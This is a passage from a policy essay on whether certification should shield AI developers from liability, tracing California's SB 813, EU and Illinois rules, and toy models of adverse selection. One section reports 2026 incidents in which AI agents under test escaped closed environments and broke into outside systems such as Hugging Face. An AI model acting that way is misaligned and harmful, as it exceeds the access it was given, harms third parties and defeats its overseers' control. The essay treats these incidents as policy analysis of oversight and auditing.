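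Revoking a certifier's licence is harder still. Under Gujarat's original rules, if an auditor lost its certification for inaccurate reports, its reports for other plants could be declared void. This gives honest plants a reason to avoid suspect auditors, but it can also punish plants that did nothing wrong. Regulators are likely to be more reluctant to ban certifiers that have more clients.

Expiry makes members pay the cost of joining again, and it matters most when that cost is a test. If a pass in the earlier test lasts two years, the test costs the three firms 15, 35 and 70, while two years of review would cost them 40, 60 and 120. Taking the test therefore saves them 25, 25 and 50. The test that attracted only the strong firm now attracts all three, and the weak firm saves twice as much as each of the others. Short expiry periods conflict with the advice to make firms commit for several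 years. A scheme can hold its members to a long commitment and still test them every year, but the strong firm then has to pay for the test every year.

The terms of a safe harbour also go out of date. As firms' true margins drift from the published one, more firms can save tax by electing it. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Amount B Is a Milestone* reports that the OECD will update the analysis behind Amount B, its matrix of margins for distributors, every five years and review the financial data annually. The OECD's sample agreements run for a fixed term but renew for another five years unless one of the countries objects. If a country ends one early, the termination applies only to tax years that begin after that calendar year ends. This delay gives honest firms time to adjust, but it also lets firms that were exploiting the terms keep using them for a few more months.

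### What the safeguards cost

Each of these safeguards brings back some of the review that the presumption was supposed to save. Without a safe harbour, the authority in the example does three reviews. With the audit scheme, it reviews the weak firm and audits each of the two members with a probability of one in four, so it does 1.5 reviews on average, half as many.

If the weak firm has only 100 to lose, the authority must audit more than half of the members to keep that firm out. Suppose it audits 60% and lowers the multiple to three, because a multiple of six would now drive out the middling firm. Joining then costs the three firms 10, 28 and 70, so the same two join, but the authority now carries out 2.2 reviews on average and saves only 0.8 of a review.

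These figures leave out the time members spend being audited. If an audit costs a firm 20, the same as an ordinary review, then auditing a quarter of members adds an average of 5 to the cost of joining. The strong firm's gain falls from 10 to 5, and the middling firm's falls to nothing. Auditing 60% of them adds 12, which makes joining more expensive than staying out for all three firms, so none of them joins.

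The OECD notes that collecting and updating the pricing data needed for more accurate terms could make a safe harbour less simple.

Extra checking can still be worth paying for. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, although they call the figures far from definitive. The reform replaced audits that the regulator thought too unreliable to use for enforcement, so even moderately accurate ones were a large improvement. An authority whose case-by-case review already works well has less to gain, because it would be paying to audit its members for information it used to get by reviewing them.

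## What legal weight do AI laws and bills give to certification?

An authority that pays for careful checks must still decide how much legal protection to give for a good result. When an AI system harms someone, a certificate might end the injured person's lawsuit, require them to produce more evidence before it can continue, count as one fact among many, or have no effect. California's SB 813 went through all four options in 18 months.

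### Two plans for private regulators

Jack Clark, who then ran policy at OpenAI, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed an early scheme in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one. Their example is commercial drones whose AI an attacker can fool. The government might set a maximum accident rate, and the private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way of keeping drone operators below it.

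Every company must have a regulator, so the scheme as a whole can't attract a disproportionate share of weak compliers, but the most lenient regulator can. The government therefore has to supervise the regulators and withdraw licences from those with poor results. This is feasible when the harm is drone accidents, which the government can count, but harder when it is a rare catastrophe.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, proposes voluntary certification. A government body would license private certifiers, and companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models could apply to one of them. A developer that met the certifier's standards and passed an audit at least once a year would be protected from civil claims over what other people did with its models. If a fraudster used one of these models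 to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer.

The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A court might still have to decide whether the developer was reckless, the kind of question the 25 mph clause was meant to avoid. The certificate would conclusively rule out claims based on ordinary carelessness. Ball also offers a weaker option for harms above a set threshold, where the certificate would create only a rebuttable presumption. The mortgage rule draws a similar line, but by interest rate rather than the size of the loss.

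### A complete defence

The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, resembled Ball's plan but offered more protection. The Attorney General would designate private certifiers, which the bill called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", to certify AI models and applications. Anyone sued for personal injury or property damage caused by an AI system could escape liability by showing that the system was certified at the time of the injury. This was an affirmative defence, meaning that the defendant had to raise and prove it. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

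Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take ten times the right dose of a medicine. The developer's own tests had shown the fault, and an engineer had emailed her manager to ask for a delay. If the chatbot were certified, the customer would lose a lawsuit under the March version, because nobody meant to hurt him. He could probably sue under Ball's plan, because his complaint is about the product's own mistake, not somebody's misuse of it.

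The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for an April hearing, pointed out that the defence would also protect companies that merely used a certified system. In the staff's example, a company notices serious safety problems in the certified software that drives its cars but puts them on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer. The staff thought companies would avoid looking for dangers in the systems they used, so that nobody could later show they had intended the harm.

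The staff made the same moral hazard argument about developers, who would have little financial reason, once certified, to do more than the certifier required. How serious this problem is depends on how strict the certifier is. The bill required certifiers to withdraw certificates from systems that stopped meeting their requirements, but it gave the public little assurance that they would be strict. Each certifier would audit its own independence from the AI industry, and the Attorney General could reject its plan for certifying systems but not change it. The staff warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors seem to have done.

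Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, told the staff that it was one of only a handful of bodies likely to qualify as certifiers. The bill required the Attorney General to designate at least one certifier.

Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate and that independent experts could revise their standards faster. That supports letting private bodies write the standards, but not letting compliance defeat a lawsuit, since certifiers could revise the standards just as quickly if certificates had no legal weight. The staff suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward for certification.

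The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing lawsuits, said that courts could already take good standards into account. A company that followed such standards could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and the court would judge how much that proved. The group also said that injured people should not lose their rights because a certifier's standards were poor.

A coalition of technology and children's groups objected to the defence because it would protect a developer whose system was certified on the day of the injury, even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate or the Attorney General had begun to remove the certifier. The bill let the Attorney General remove a certifier after a system it had certified caused significant harm, but removal would not help the person whose injury had revealed the problem.

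Industry groups also opposed the bill, although their members stood to gain the protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, and that the Attorney General's office was the wrong body to judge technical plans. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted California to use established standards bodies and worried that the new certifiers would pay too little attention to industry.

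### A presumption that might have done very little

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption covered only developers, so the company in the self-driving example would have lost its protection. The amendments also clarified that certifiers would certify particular systems, not whole companies, and required the Attorney General to write rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest.

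The committee approved the bill 10–0. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May version would let someone suing a developer overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

Under California law, some presumptions shift the burden of proof, while weaker ones disappear once the other side produces enough evidence against them. The amended wording reads more like the weaker kind. The pharmacy customer could overcome the presumption with the engineer's email, and the jury would then decide the case as if the developer had no certificate.

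Such a presumption of reasonable care would rarely change the result of a negligence suit, because the plaintiff already has to prove that the defendant was careless. It also would not defeat a claim that doesn't depend on carelessness. California holds the makers of defective products liable even if they were careful, although lawyers disagree about when software counts as a product. The March defence covered both kinds of claim.

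The presumption might still have helped developers in borderline cases, or persuaded some injured people not to sue. But in its fiscal estimate, the committee assumed that the presumption could encourage more lawsuits and make cases more complex. It is hard to see why a presumption in the defendant's favour would encourage anyone to sue. The committee left the total cost unknown, but estimated that each day in court would cost about $10,500 in staff time.

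### Certificates without legal weight

By January 2026, SB 813 had a new structure. A state commission would designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside assessors that would certify AI systems and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's provisions at that stage, and none gives a certificate any effect in court. (Its section on costs still mentions the presumption, but that text seems to be left over from the earlier version.)

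Fathom still supported the bill. It argued that IVOs could adjust their oversight as the technology and its risks changed, and compared them to the private bodies that set accounting standards and certify green buildings. It also continued to describe the bill as a way to reduce legal risk, which was harder to justify without the presumption. TechNet now complained that the framework lacked "clear incentives". A developer that paid for a certificate would get only the trust that came with it, as websites did when they paid for privacy seals.

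The Senate passed the bill 31–7. By June it contained two kinds of standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Ordinary auditors would check whether a system met state law's minimum, and IVOs would check whether it went well beyond that. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, said the higher standard would give developers a credible way to show that they exceeded the minimum.

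This is an attempt to create the kind of signal Spence described, and it depends on customers caring about the higher standard. Without legal protection, weak developers would also have less to gain from qualifying on a technicality.

The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could understand AI in fields as different as health care, transport and finance. It also asked whether their standards would be advice, or benchmarks that companies would in effect have to meet. McNerney had by then agreed to further amendments, one of which partly answered that question. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system had been audited under one of the published standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

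The Consumer Attorneys were no longer registered opponents in July. The new clause may explain the change, because it was close to what they had asked for in 2025, which was to let courts consider a company's compliance and decide how much weight to give it.

In late August, the legislature removed the commission and both kinds of standard. The governor, Gavin Newsom, signed what remained on 9 September 2026.

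### What the signed law does

The final text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is mostly about who may call itself an IVO. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and the law expressly disclaims state endorsement of any AI system.

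The clause about lawsuits remained, with small changes. It treats "the fact that an audit has been performed" under a standard identified through the law as relevant, but doesn't mention whether the audit went well. It applies to anyone sued over developing, modifying or using an AI system.

In the pharmacy case, the developer could tell the jury that an auditor had examined its controls. The customer could answer with the engineer's email. If he obtained the audit report and it listed the fault as unresolved, the audit would help him more than it would help the developer. A law firm's guide on Mondaq says the clause's exact meaning is unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

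The clause may add little to existing law if, as the Consumer Attorneys said, courts could already consider such evidence. It could mainly stop a judge from excluding the audit as irrelevant, or remind companies that a jury might ask about one.

That second possibility worried the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent the day after the August amendments, it welcomed the removal of the commission but argued that the clause could make voluntary audits a practical necessity. It wanted the bill to add that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The signed law provides that failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability. It doesn't address companies that had no audit, so a lawyer could still try to use the lack of one as a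 piece of evidence.

The trade group also found that the amendments had created a gap. The clause depends on an audit under an "identified" standard, but the commission that was supposed to publish standards no longer exists. The law requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on identifying standards, but it doesn't specify who makes the final choice or how a court would know that a standard applied to a particular system. Until the agency settles this, a developer can't be sure which audits the clause covers.

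The joining condition shows how much the change in legal weight affects who buys a certificate. Suppose a careful developer expects lawsuits to cost it 5, a careless one expects them to cost 100, and a certificate costs 20. Under the March 2025 defence, the certificate removes nearly all of the lawsuit costs, so the careless developer gains about 80 and the careful one loses about 15. If an audit reduces the expected cost of lawsuits by only a tenth, the careless developer saves just 10 and neither buys a certificate. The signed law therefore gives weak compliers much less reason to join, but strong compliers still have hardly any.

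### Regulating the auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, anyone who conducts the kind of AI audits the laws cover must register with the state. These audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so they may provide little evidence about whether a particular chatbot gives safe advice.

According to Mondaq, auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the client within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years, and each report must describe any deficiencies, how the company should remedy them, and the audit's limitations. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules.

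AB 1405 presumes that certified accountants in good standing meet some of its requirements on independence and reporting. This avoids duplication, because accountants already have a regulator. But the presumption concerns their professional conduct and doesn't show that they know how to test an AI model.

Neither law stops a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor. Under SB 813, an IVO can charge a reasonable market rate to the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out an explicit bonus for a favourable report, but the IVO may still hope to be hired again, which was also part of the problem in Gujarat.

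On 18 September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up both laws. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 instead of January 2028. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside frontier developers' offices and having them verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

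The resulting report moved away from voluntary certification. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its main recommendations are that the state set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing while training, developing and deploying their models. Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on the report. Compulsory, independent verification against government standards has much in common with the model she and Clark proposed in 2019.

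According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report recommends that the state license IVOs, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider choosing which IVO carries out each evaluation. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. If the state assigned the auditors, the scheme would be closer to the reformed audits in Gujarat, although that reform also changed how auditors were paid and checked.

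CalMatters' list of the recommendations includes no protection from lawsuits for developers that pass the tests. If testing is mandatory, the state can leave liability as it is, because it doesn't need to persuade developers to volunteer.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. All pending bills lapsed when its session ended on 30 November, and members could introduce new ones from 7 December, according to an interview in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). This did not affect SB 813 and AB 1405, which were already law. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that McNerney has proposed a new bill to set safety standards and require evaluations. Newsom also planned another executive order to let agencies start preparing before any bill passed. His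 successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to put independent verification into law.

### Standards and codes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives developers two ways to show that they comply, which carry different legal weight. One is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. Once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed under Article 40 to meet the legal requirements it covers. A developer that follows a standard on record-keeping, for example, is not presumed to meet its cybersecurity duties.

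Lawyers generally regard this presumption of compliance as rebuttable. Authorities can also order a company to fix a system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk. The presumption covers only compliance with the Act, so it doesn't decide whether an injured person can claim compensation.

Following a standard can also spare a company an outside check. For certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, a developer may assess its own compliance if it has fully applied the relevant standards; otherwise it must go to an independent assessor. This gives developers a reason to adopt the standards, but the authority may learn least about those that wrongly claim to have followed them.

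At the end of 2025 the presumption was still theoretical, because the EU had not listed any harmonised standard under the Act. The European bodies were drafting standards for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education, not for general-purpose AI models.

Under Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act, a developer of a general-purpose AI model may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The Commission published a code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign it must show that it complies by other adequate means.

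The Act does not use the words "presumption of conformity" for the code. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories keep their commitments, and that it might take those commitments into account when setting a fine. Developers that did not sign could expect more requests for information. In the joining condition, signing reduces R, the cost of ordinary review, and may also reduce the sanctions a developer expects.

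The Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law, so signing the code is not a safe harbour in the strict sense. Signing also gives the Commission a list of written promises to check the developer against. This should make signing less attractive to developers that don't intend to comply, if the Commission does check.

Another of the Act's presumptions works against developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The threshold works like the size limits in tax safe harbours, except that crossing it adds duties instead of removing a protection.

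### Audits that developers can't decline

Illinois's SB 315 makes annual outside audits compulsory for developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor checks that the developer complies with the law, which also requires developers to publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. Tam writes in *United States* that the audits begin in 2028.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can see the full report, while the public gets a summary. The committee mentions no legal benefit from a good audit, though a bad one can help the Attorney General decide whom to investigate.

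A careless developer with enough revenue therefore can't avoid the audit by opting out. It can still look for a lenient auditor, because the law lets developers hire their own. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill, but this is weak evidence about how well they comply, since a developer might back a compulsory rule because it binds competitors.

Compulsory audits have been harder to pass in California. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, would have required a yearly audit of each large developer's compliance with its own safety plan, but the final law has no such requirement. Several other California AI bills lost similar provisions. Business groups had argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no agreed standards. SB 813 and AB 1405 partly address that objection by establishing who can be an auditor, which may make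 a future audit requirement easier to pass.

Members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one every six months to verify their compliance and assess how well they were controlling risks. The IVOs would send their results to the centre, which could refer cases to the US Attorney General.

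Anthropic published its own framework that month. It would require developers to give an independent evaluator their most capable models and unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would then publish a review of whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions. Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer for money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, arguing that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards.

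The committee's summaries of the draft Act and of Anthropic's framework mention no presumption that would protect a developer from lawsuits. Both schemes are compulsory, so neither needs a reward to get developers to take part, but a compulsory scheme can still include such a presumption. Manufacturers' compliance with safety rules often comes up in lawsuits over their products, and if audits became expensive, developers would have reason to ask that their compliance count in their favour too.

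Tam reported in late November that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits or testing before release, but that none had become law. Congress could override state laws such as those in Illinois and California. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says he has heard in Washington that an override is unlikely before the new Congress meets, and he expects court challenges to be the bigger risk. He supports California's plan and wants readers to campaign for it, so his forecast may be optimistic.

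The table assigns each measure one of the four grades. "None" means the measure itself adds no legal weight to certification. A court may still hear evidence of an audit under its ordinary rules.

| Measure | Must developers take part? | Legal weight of certification or an audit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | No | Conclusive against claims over misuse by others, except for recklessness and similar conduct; optionally a rebuttable presumption for larger harms | Proposal |
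| SB 813, March 2025 | No | Conclusive, except for intentional misconduct | Replaced |
| SB 813, May 2025 | No | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Replaced |
| SB 813, January 2026 | No | None | Replaced |
| SB 813 as signed | No | Evidence that a court may consider | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| California's November recommendations | Yes | None listed | Not binding |
| EU harmonised standards | No, but the Act's duties apply anyway | Rebuttable presumption of conformity with the Act | Law |
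| EU code of practice | No, but the Act's duties apply anyway | Evidence of compliance, with lighter scrutiny for signatories | In use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | None mentioned | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, for large frontier developers | None mentioned | Draft |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes, for the developers it covers | None mentioned | Proposal |

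## Would a certification safe harbour work for frontier AI developers?

A compulsory audit covers every developer, so it can't attract mainly the weakest compliers. If a legislature offered legal protection to developers that volunteered for certification, it would need to know which ones were likely to come forward. Tax schemes and privacy seals are only a rough guide, because there are few frontier developers, their models change quickly, nobody can measure safety well, and the worst harms would be too large for anyone to compensate. These differences don't all affect selection in the same direction.

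### How frontier AI differs from tax and privacy seals

The UK's flat-rate VAT scheme had 411,000 users in 2016, whereas *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. Officials and journalists know all five by name, so a developer that refused a certificate would have to explain why. That discourages strong and weak compliers alike from staying out. If all five join for that reason, membership doesn't show which of them comply well.

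The small number of developers also weakens the case for using private certifiers at all. Khan points out that governments turn to private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do themselves. Five developers are few enough for a government team to examine each one, though she accepts that the work could grow as developers release more models and use more of them internally.

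A consultant who joined the VAT scheme in March probably ran much the same business in September, but a frontier developer may have replaced its best model by then. If a certificate carries over to new versions, it is most valuable to a developer that plans risky changes, and no check on entry would reveal those plans. This makes adverse selection more likely. Requiring a test for every version makes it less likely, because a developer that already tests each version thoroughly has less extra work to do than one that doesn't. But frequent testing also puts a heavier burden on developers that release often, however careful they are.

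Measurement is a more serious problem. Khan notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. A test that doesn't separate good practice from bad puts about the same burden on every applicant, so the safe harbour attracts the developers with the most to fear from lawsuits.

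Poor measurement has a second effect that partly offsets this. A developer can act only on what it knows about itself, and if it can't determine from its own tests whether a model is dangerous, it may not know that it is a weak complier. But it would still know how much it spends on testing and how often managers overrule the testers.

The size of the possible harm also affects who gains from legal protection. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power because an accident in either could exceed the whole industry's ability to compensate the victims. Suppose an accident would cost 1,000, but a developer could pay only 200 before going bankrupt. A careful developer has a 1% chance of causing an accident and a careless one has a 4% chance. Their expected harms are 10 and 40, but their expected payments are only 2 and 8. The careless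 developer's expected harm is 30 higher, but its expected payment is only 6 higher, so it gains less from legal protection than the danger it poses would suggest. This weakens adverse selection, but only because the law was already failing to make either developer pay for most of the damage.

### Who signed the European code

The closest evidence on who would volunteer comes from the EU's code of practice, whose signatories can expect lighter scrutiny. A developer can opt out of any of the code's three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it then loses the benefits of signing for that part of the law. It might instead compare its own measures with the code's, and officials may ask more often to test its models.

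Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Google signed in full but complained, in a statement Euronews quoted, that the rules might slow approvals, expose trade secrets and depart from EU copyright law.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Outlook Business says that xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful.

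Meta refused to sign any part of the code of practice. According to Euronews, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission had already made clear that companies could leave out chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), so Meta could have signed only part of the code, as xAI did.

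The list of signatories has since shrunk. An older version of the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named 28 full signatories plus xAI, and a later version names 21 plus xAI. Eight small organisations, including Lawise and Humane Technology, have gone, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission doesn't explain the departures. Companies could sign before they had a model the code covered, so some may have given up plans to build one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are still listed, and Meta is still absent.

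The code's requirements for signatories have also become more specific. In July 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, met the signatories to discuss how they should monitor models after release. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that developers' assessments of serious risks should now take account of how people use a model, as well as tests before release.

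### Why these signatures don't reveal selection

xAI's partial signature looks the most informative. A developer that mainly feared an examination of its safety work could have signed the other two chapters and left that one out. But it could also have signed the safety chapter to get lighter scrutiny of that work, and then a signature would be a bad sign.

Signing early carried little risk. The first companies signed a year before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, a power it gained on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission also said it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so a weak complier could sign in 2025 and decide later whether to stay.

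Even if a researcher knew exactly how well each frontier developer complied, there would be too few developers to show whether stronger or weaker compliers tend to sign. If we count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta as the frontier developers, four signed the safety chapter and one refused. If the refuser were the weakest complier, that would look like advantageous selection, but it would happen by chance one time in five. The refuser would be the strongest complier just as often. Researchers usually want a probability below one in 20 before they rule out chance, and no ranking of five developers with a single refusal can provide that.

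Adding Chinese developers would make it less likely that a perfect split between stronger and weaker compliers arose by luck. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are also missing from the list, which makes four signatories and four non-signatories. The chance that the signatories would be the four strongest compliers by luck is only one in 70. But such a split could reflect nationality more than compliance, because three of the four non-signatories are Chinese and may have stayed out for reasons to do with their business in Europe or their position at home.

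Known safety failures don't provide a fair ranking either. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, about AI agents that escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta. The number of known incidents also depends partly on how hard each developer looked for them.

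### What a certificate would have been worth during the 2026 incidents

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI began testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet. Agents then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

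*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers.

Apparently prompted by this, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The test environments should have been closed, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Claude got in through weak passwords or systems that required no login. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the tests dated back to April, so the problem had gone unnoticed for around three months.

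Suppose an independent assessor had certified a developer in Anthropic's position on 1 June. The developer didn't know about the April tests, so it would have had nothing to disclose, and a penalty for lying on entry would not have applied. A customer who saw the certificate would have learned, correctly, that nobody had found a problem. The same configuration error might have led to a break-in at another organisation on 2 June. If the certificate were a complete defence for any injury while it was valid, that organisation could not recover its losses, even though the fault existed when the assessor approved the controls.

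Reading more records would probably not have helped much. If each of the three incidents came from a single run, an assessor who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs out of the 140,000 would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one of them. Reading 10,000 would have raised the chance to about 20%.

Testing the controls would have been cheaper. An assessor could have tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment, which would have exposed the configuration error if it was present that day. This would not have worked at OpenAI, where the agent used a flaw that nobody knew about. The assessor could instead have staged a harmless escape there and timed how long the staff took to notice. A certificate based on such exercises would at least show how quickly a developer detects trouble, which matters more than a clean record if the developer doesn't know about its own failures.

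A certificate for released products might have missed both cases, because the models were still being tested. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the same difficulty with the AI Act. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market.

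Even after developers signed the code, the Commission did not have a full view of events. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and sent OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions on 6 November. Virkkunen, quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), said that companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

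The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, although the decision could slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only the requests for information and has not found that either company broke the law. An open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* argues that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

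### Two developers and two tests

Which developers choose certification depends on both the test and the protection that comes with passing it. Suppose a careful developer expects lawsuits to cost it 40 a year and a careless one expects them to cost 100. A lax test costs each of them 12. A rigorous test costs the careful developer 15 and the careless one 70, because the careless one must fix problems before it can pass. The table shows what each gains from joining.

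| Liability removed | Lax test, careful | Lax test, careless | Rigorous test, careful | Rigorous test, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | 88 | 25 | 30 |
| Half | 8 | 38 | 5 | −20 |
| A quarter | −2 | 13 | −5 | −45 |

If certification removes all liability, both developers join under either test. The careless developer has to make repairs to pass the rigorous test, but still gains more than the careful one. If certification removes half the liability, both take the lax test, but only the careful developer takes the rigorous one. If it removes a quarter, only the careless developer takes the lax test, and neither takes the rigorous one.

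A developer joins if the scheme removes more expected liability than the test costs. The careful developer takes the rigorous test once the scheme removes more than 37.5% of its liability (15 divided by 40), and the careless one once it removes more than 70%. Between those figures, the scheme attracts only the careful developer. With the lax test, the careless developer joins above 12% and the careful one only above 30%, so no level of protection attracts the careful developer alone.

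Some levels of protection will attract only the careful developer if the careless developer's test cost exceeds the careful one's by a larger factor than its liability does. Here the careless developer faces two and a half times the liability but nearly five times the test cost. If coaching cut its test cost from 70 to 35, it would join at 35% protection, which is too low to attract the careful developer, so no level would attract only the careful one.

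These figures also assume that the repairs do not affect later lawsuits. If the repairs cut the careless developer's expected liability from 100 to 80, and the safe harbour removed half of what was left, joining would cost it 70 for the test plus 40 in lawsuits. It would still prefer to stay out and pay 100. If the repairs cut its expected liability to 50, joining would cost 95 and it would take the test. That would be a good outcome, because the scheme would have led to repairs that the developer would not have made otherwise.

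Bankruptcy can reverse the result. Suppose neither developer could pay for its worst accidents, and so they expect to pay only 20 and 30. If certification removes half of that, the lax test attracts only the careless developer and the rigorous test attracts neither. To attract the careful developer, a legislature would have to remove more than three-quarters of its liability, even though the harm that developer might cause hasn't changed.

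To choose the right level of protection, a legislature would need to know developers' costs and expected liabilities, and it can't observe either. A tax authority can adjust its terms after watching thousands of firms respond, as India has done with its safe harbour margins. A legislature would learn far less from five developers, and one of them might cause an accident before the legislature revised the level of protection.

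### Protection, compulsion or government evaluation

Supporters of a safe harbour would offer developers protection to get them to accept scrutiny. Ball's plan is one example. Kierans and colleagues propose that a federal body certify developers that thoroughly document their safety decisions, and that certified developers have limited liability. They argue that compulsory certification faces political obstacles, but that a limit on liability could persuade developers to volunteer.

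Kierans and colleagues model their proposal on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can obtain. The cap is meant to get victims paid quickly, and they acknowledge that it does not reduce the harm itself.

An American reactor can't operate without a federal licence, so its owner has to accept inspection with or without the liability cap. The comparison therefore doesn't show that protection gets companies to volunteer for inspection. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain responsible for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. That principle counts against Ball's proposal to protect certified developers when other people misuse their models.

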